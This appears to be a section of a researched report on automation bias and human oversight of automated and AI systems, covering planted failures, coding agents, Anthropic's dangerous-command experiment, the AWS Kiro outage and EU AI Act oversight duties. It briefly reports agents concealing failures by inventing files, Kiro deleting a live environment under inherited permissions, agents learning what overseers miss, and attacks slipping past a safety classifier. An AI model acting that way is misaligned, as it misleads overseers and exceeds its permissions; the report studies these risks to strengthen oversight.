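The main drawback of requiring a full judgment before every piece of advice is that it uses up much of the time the aid was supposed to save, and rushing the judgment defeats its purpose. In another 2023 experiment, people with less time for the final decision relied more on the AI's suggestion, while those with longer to look at the problem beforehand trusted themselves more. A hospital could save time by asking for an independent judgment only in high-risk cases and in a random sample of the rest. The random sample would also show how often the software and its users disagree, which nobody can tell if users always see its answer first.

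### Keeping people involved in the work

A system can report what is happening and leave the choice of action to the person. One display in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiments showed where the ice was and left the pilot to work out the response, which gave the pilot a chance to notice if the diagnosis didn't fit.

Operators may not have time to work out a response themselves. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems give a spoken instruction because two aircraft may be seconds apart. Without a recommendation, operators also lose some of the benefit when the system is right, particularly if they wouldn't have known what to do. More detail doesn't always improve decisions either. In the 2023 study of job candidates, people checked more when the dashboard showed separate scores for education, skills and personality than when it showed a single combined score, but their decisions were about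 equally good.

Operators can also do the automated task by hand from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in 1996 with the flight simulation used in earlier studies of complacency. Participants monitored an automated engine display through three half-hour sessions while doing two other tasks. Some took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. All groups had noticed few of the automation's failures before that, but afterwards those who had taken over noticed significantly more than the others.

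Giving up ten minutes out of 90 is a substantial drawback when people have automated a task to reduce their workload, and the experiment can't show how long the benefit would last in a job. The right practice also depends on which skills are fading. A few manual landings would do little for pilots like those in Casner's study, who had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying. They would need to practise navigating without the map display, or predicting what the automation will do next and checking whether it does.

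### Planting failures

People can't practise catching failures that almost never happen, so some employers add artificial ones. In airport security, software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener responds, or lets the bag through, a message reveals that the threat was not real.

Experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A later study by Wolfe's group found the same effect in newly trained US airport screeners looking for threats.

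In a further series of experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people who saw targets more often missed fewer of them but also raised more false alarms, so much of the change was a greater readiness to report a target rather than a better ability to see one. At an airport, that means opening more bags by hand, which can still be worthwhile because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless suitcase. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback kept people more willing to report a target during later stretches when targets were rare. Using such bursts would take fewer resources than planting targets all day.

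Screeners search the images themselves, so findings about them apply only loosely to people who supervise software. In the closest evidence on software, students who had seen an aid miss faults during training caught its next miss much more often. It is also hard to tell from airport data whether projected threats help screeners find real bombs, because real bombs are so rare.

Planted failures work partly by giving people a false impression of how often the system fails. Suppose software fails once in 10,000 uses and the employer plants a failure in one use out of 100. Nearly all the failures operators see will then be artificial. If they decide whether to check by recalling 20 past uses, as the research on rare events suggests, the chance that none of them failed drops from 99.8% to about 82%. Planting one in 20 would lower it to 36%, but 5% of operators' cases would then be tests. An operator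 could know the true failure rate and still check more because of the planted failures.

Planted failures also let managers measure the chance that a check catches an error, which they would otherwise have to guess. This takes a fair number of tests. If an operator catches 18 out of 20 planted failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 99%.

Planted failures have to look like real ones, and practice with a problem the software misses may not prepare operators for one it misdiagnoses. Operators may also start to treat every oddity as a test, which is dangerous if they respond more slowly to tests than to real trouble. A false reading on a live control system could lead someone to shut a valve before the message revealing the test appears, so a plant would have to run many of these tests in a simulator.

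Tests of the alarm system itself carry less risk. If FirstEnergy's software had generated a harmless test alarm every ten minutes, the first missing one would have been due by 2:24 p.m., about 40 minutes before the first of the three lines shut off for good. A separate program would have had to alert the operators when a test alarm failed to arrive.

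## Do the findings hold for AI in critical infrastructure?

Most experiments on trust in automation used alarms, autopilots and simulated aids that followed fixed rules. AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and companies want to use them to help run power grids, railways and air traffic. Recent studies of programmers show lapses much like those of pilots and students in older experiments. There is far less evidence on AI in control rooms, and much of the recent work on it consists of proposals.

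### What AI changes for its users

An AI system's failures are harder to predict than those of other software because they need not occur in the cases that people find difficult. An assistant for grid operators might be reliable on ordinary days but not during storms, and its overall failure rate wouldn't show the difference.

Variable reliability therefore makes calibration harder, unless users can recognise the risky cases or the system flags them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that even experienced programmers rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their expertise, for example in an unfamiliar programming language. There is some evidence that AI can flag difficult cases. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that can take actions such as running code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic,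 2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

After a model is updated, users may miss more errors even if the new version makes fewer, because what they learned about the old version may no longer apply. Suppose the old version makes ten errors in 1,000 uses, eight of them in cases that users have learned to check. If the checks catch all eight, users miss two errors. The new version makes only five errors in 1,000 uses, but in cases where users don't expect them, so users miss all five until they learn where it fails.

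Users could protect themselves by checking more for a while after each update. Anthropic's data show no sign of this, though they are a crude test. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic thinks this may be partly because users gradually came to trust it more. Developers can help with calibration by running thousands of recorded cases through a new version before releasing it. This can reveal which familiar cases have got worse, but not how the new version will handle a situation that nobody has recorded.

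A language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. This makes calibration harder, because users count errors they don't notice as successes. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also describe agents that concealed a failure by inventing a file or substituting another source for one they couldn't reach. Silent failures occurred long before language models, as when the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver displayed wrong positions as precisely as right ones.

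AI agents may complete many steps before anyone checks their work. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Someone who sees only the result may not be able to tell which step went wrong, and some steps, such as deleting a database, may be impossible to undo. But a finished result can be easier to check than 50 separate steps, particularly if there is a good test for it. Agents therefore make calibration harder when actions are irreversible or results are hard to test, and may make it easier in other cases.

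A more basic objection is that calibration may not be the right goal for some uses of AI. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration makes sense only if the system's output can be checked against a fixed standard. Many decisions have no such standard, because people are still working out what they want or can never learn how the alternatives would have turned out. The objection applies to only part of the work in a control room. An operator can find out whether a line overloaded, but may never know whether cutting power to a factory was the best way to prevent an overload.

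### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code's users can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent run and interrupt it if something looks wrong. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

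Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but interruptions would rise anyway as users stopped approving each step, because people who approve each step have little need to interrupt. Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching errors. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

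The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked giving an agent this much freedom may have stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions. Following the same users over time would show how much each one changed.

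In a separate analysis of agents built by Anthropic's customers, harder tasks got less supervision. Humans were involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This could be because people allocate their attention poorly, or because nobody can approve every step of a very long task.

These data show how much people supervise agents, but not whether that is the right amount, which depends on how often the agents fail and how much harm the failures do. Anthropic's figures on its own staff are slightly more informative because they include a success rate. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Well-calibrated users would also intervene less as a system improved, but their interventions would not necessarily fall by the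 same amount.

### Approving a dangerous command

A better test is whether people notice when an agent proposes something harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An AI classifier that automatically reviews each command blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

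Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Boredom, tiredness and growing trust could each explain the decline. The test environment was artificial and put none of the testers' own files at risk, so they had less reason to care than a programmer at work. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about.

Anthropic adds that real users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger.

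When people catch so few dangerous commands, reading the requests may hardly be worth their time. Suppose reading a request takes five seconds and a dangerous command causes 20 hours of work. If the reader has a 17% chance of catching the danger, reading saves time overall when more than about one command in 2,400 is dangerous. If the chance is 5%, more than about one in 720 must be dangerous. A programmer whose attention is fading therefore has less reason to keep reading, much as a pilot who has lost the skill to check the automation has less reason to check it.

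Human review also added very little to the automatic classifier. Testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so combining both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. Many of the commands the classifier missed were apparently also hard for people to recognise.

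These results come from a company that sells the product and gains if customers accept the automatic check. The article doesn't report how often the check blocks harmless commands, so it doesn't show how much useful work the check prevents. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence from real use is less convincing than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

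### An outage with a missing check

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service in mainland China failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needed approval from two people but had inherited broader permissions from the engineer using it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* quotes an employee who called at least two such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

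Amazon rejects this account. It blames misconfigured access controls and calls the involvement of AI a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Both explanations could be partly right. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but the company had let an agent use permissions meant for a person.

The reports don't mention anyone reading and approving Kiro's plan, so the outage is better evidence of a missing check than of automation bias. The incidents at Meta and Amazon in March 2026 are better evidence of automation bias, because engineers followed wrong advice from AI without verifying it. A second approval might not have prevented the Kiro outage. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, independently of each other, together they would catch about a quarter. Engineers responsible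 for a live service are probably more careful than paid testers, but nobody has published a comparable figure for them.

### Cadets and aircraft

Military crews have both rejected correct information from automated systems and acted on wrong information. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. In 2003 US Patriot missile crews in Iraq fired on a British and an American aircraft that their system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that a later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system and training that put too little emphasis on verification.

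Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin studied future officers in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each pictured aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or younger, had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

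On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The trial totals used for these percentages apparently include trials in which the advice was right. In the paper's statistical model of the trials with wrong advice, the rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often.

Cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often (in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials), but these figures are probably misleading. The paper says the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets' 516 trials are about as many as there would be if it covered every easier picture with AI advice (236 cadets, five pictures each, AI advice on about 44%). If so, people who were right from the start, and had nothing to change, would count as having rejected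 correct advice.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told it had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when told its testing was unfinished. The public's rates were almost the same in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). This is the most encouraging result in the study, because calibration requires responding to evidence of reliability. Average trust in AI was nearly equal in the two groups (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the ratings would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

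Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap, but the study can't separate training from other differences. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. If members of the public knew they were guessing, they had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, but the groups also differed in nationality and motivation, and their surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were students with nothing at stake beyond a small course bonus, so the results may not apply to officers in combat.

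### Plans for grids, railways and air traffic

The best studies of professional operators, such as Metzger and Parasuraman's with air traffic controllers and Jamieson and Skraaning's with nuclear crews, predate current AI. Neither shows how operators would respond to an AI system that confidently recommends the wrong action.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe possible uses of AI that they developed with European grid, railway and air traffic organisations. One is an assistant that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded power lines. Another would reschedule trains after a disruption, either automatically or by exchanging proposals with a dispatcher. In air traffic management, AI would suggest when to split or merge sectors of airspace. These uses are only proposed, so we can't learn from them how often operators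 would accept a bad recommendation.

Grid operators have an advantage over many users of AI. According to Mussi and colleagues, operators already try out possible solutions by hand and verify them in simulations, so they could test an AI's recommendation the same way before carrying it out. The check would be independent as long as the simulation didn't use the same faulty data as the AI.

The check would also have to be quick. Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time the action needs. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a generator needs 12 minutes to respond, the operator has eight minutes to decide. A five-minute simulation would have to start within the first three. If an assistant took six minutes to produce its advice, the operator would not have enough time left to check it.

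The nuclear industry is also considering AI for slower work, such as reviewing the long safety documents that plant owners submit to regulators. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on this use. Reviewers who have months to work don't face the time pressure that pushed pilots toward quick decisions, and several people usually examine the same document. Stein worries that reviewers may gradually stop reading the underlying evidence if the AI's summaries are nearly always right.

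Several layers of review protect against this only if the reviewers work independently. Reviewers who all start from the same AI summary may overlook the same omissions. Stein proposes independent verification, links from each AI finding to its evidence, and regular reviews without AI. Nobody has yet shown how well these measures work in nuclear regulation.

### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

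Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that when people oversee AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, a user has to pursue their own goal while judging plans, actions and explanations that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Requests for approval become so frequent that people stop considering them. Over months or years, people also lose the skills they need to judge the work because the agent does most of it.

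They add that careless approval could make future agents worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, they reward whatever people approve, including confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. An agent might learn which problems its users are unlikely to notice.

The evidence is strongest for fatigue. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is what Mitchell and colleagues would predict, but it happened within one session, which is too short for anyone to lose professional skill. Evidence of lasting harm is weaker. It includes programmers' accounts of their own experience and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain connectivity is a very indirect measure of the ability to spot an agent's mistakes. The effect on training is a reasonable prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues call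 it only a potential feedback loop.

Their slogan also combines fatigue and loss of skill, which have different solutions. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, but someone who has lost a skill needs practice. They probably lost it because they stopped doing the work, and that would happen even if nobody oversaw the agent. The loss of skill is therefore an argument for practice rather than against oversight.

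One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person can evaluate a search result before using it, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to keep up. Both points are fair, but the rise in interruptions among experienced users gives the objection some support. People may be finding a form of supervision that suits them better than constantly approving actions.

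Mitchell and colleagues want to support human overseers rather than remove them. They suggest grouping related actions for joint review, rotating reviewers, enforcing breaks and not letting people grant approvals they benefit from. They also suggest tracking signs of fading attention, such as approval times that don't increase as the work gets more complex. They acknowledge that employers could misuse such data to judge staff.

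### Dividing the checks between people and software

One reason to keep human review is that people may have information the software lacks. A train dispatcher may have heard about a crowd at a station, and an engineer may know that a database marked as a test copy holds real records. People can also question whether a task is a good idea. An automatic check is also software, with an unknown rate of rare failures, and if it uses the same AI model as the agent, it may miss the same problems.

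Unlike a person who gets bored, the classifier in Anthropic's experiment blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. It did worse at first against deliberate attacks. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved it, it missed 7%. These attacks were harder than normal work, so neither figure is its failure rate in everyday use.

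A sensible division is to have software screen every action and people examine those it flags, along with any that could do severe or irreversible damage. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands a day, one of which is dangerous, and the automatic check flags 89% of dangerous commands and 2% of harmless ones. A person would have about 21 flagged commands a day to examine instead of 1,000, and about one in 24 of those would be dangerous. The person could spend much longer on each command. Wolfe also found in experiments on visual search that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

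Under this arrangement, nobody reviews the dangerous commands that the check misses, so somebody should still examine a random sample of the commands it doesn't flag. The arrangement also depends on the 2% figure, which is invented for the example. If the check flagged 20% of harmless commands, the reviewer would face about 200 a day and might soon approve them by reflex. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include most changes to a power grid's controls.

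### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, as quoted by activemind.legal.

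These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for AI in critical infrastructure and other listed uses, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

The amendment also narrows which systems count as high-risk. The Act covers AI in electricity, gas, water and road traffic if it is a "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines as AI whose provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The definition excludes AI meant solely for user assistance or performance optimisation. A provider might therefore describe a grid assistant as a tool for using lines more efficiently, even though an operator who followed its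 wrong advice could overload one. The regulation also softens the duty to train staff. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

Other industries have their own rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment also changed EU civil aviation law and moved machinery toward sector-specific rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency have detailed guidance on how nuclear plant operators work with automation. Stein points out that this guidance covers regulated companies' systems, but not the regulators' own use of AI to review safety documents.

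In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several partner countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. In this guidance, which has no legal force of its own, the agencies advise operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether they need it for a given task, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and fail-safes in place.

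### How the duties compare with the evidence

Article 14's duties correspond only partly to remedies that researchers have tested:

| What users must be able to do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Remain aware of automation bias | Students who learned about it followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unreported events |
| Understand the system's limits | Pilots stalled less often with a live display of an aid's confidence; general descriptions of weaknesses had mixed results |
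| Interpret the output | Explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to check |
| Override the output | Participants in most experiments could do this and often didn't |
| Stop the system | This helps only if somebody notices the problem in time |

Article 14 matches the findings least well on omission errors. Knowing about automation bias does little to help an operator whose AI fails to give a warning, as FirstEnergy's alarms did, and there is no output to override. Test alarms, planted failures and practice without the system address this more directly, but Article 14 doesn't mention any of them.

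Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for making providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, because this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can write a warning into the manual, but the employer decides how many screens each operator watches and how long a shift lasts. The Act does require employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this doesn't guarantee that they have enough time to check the system's output.

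Much will depend on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether operators would press it requires giving them faulty output and observing what they do.
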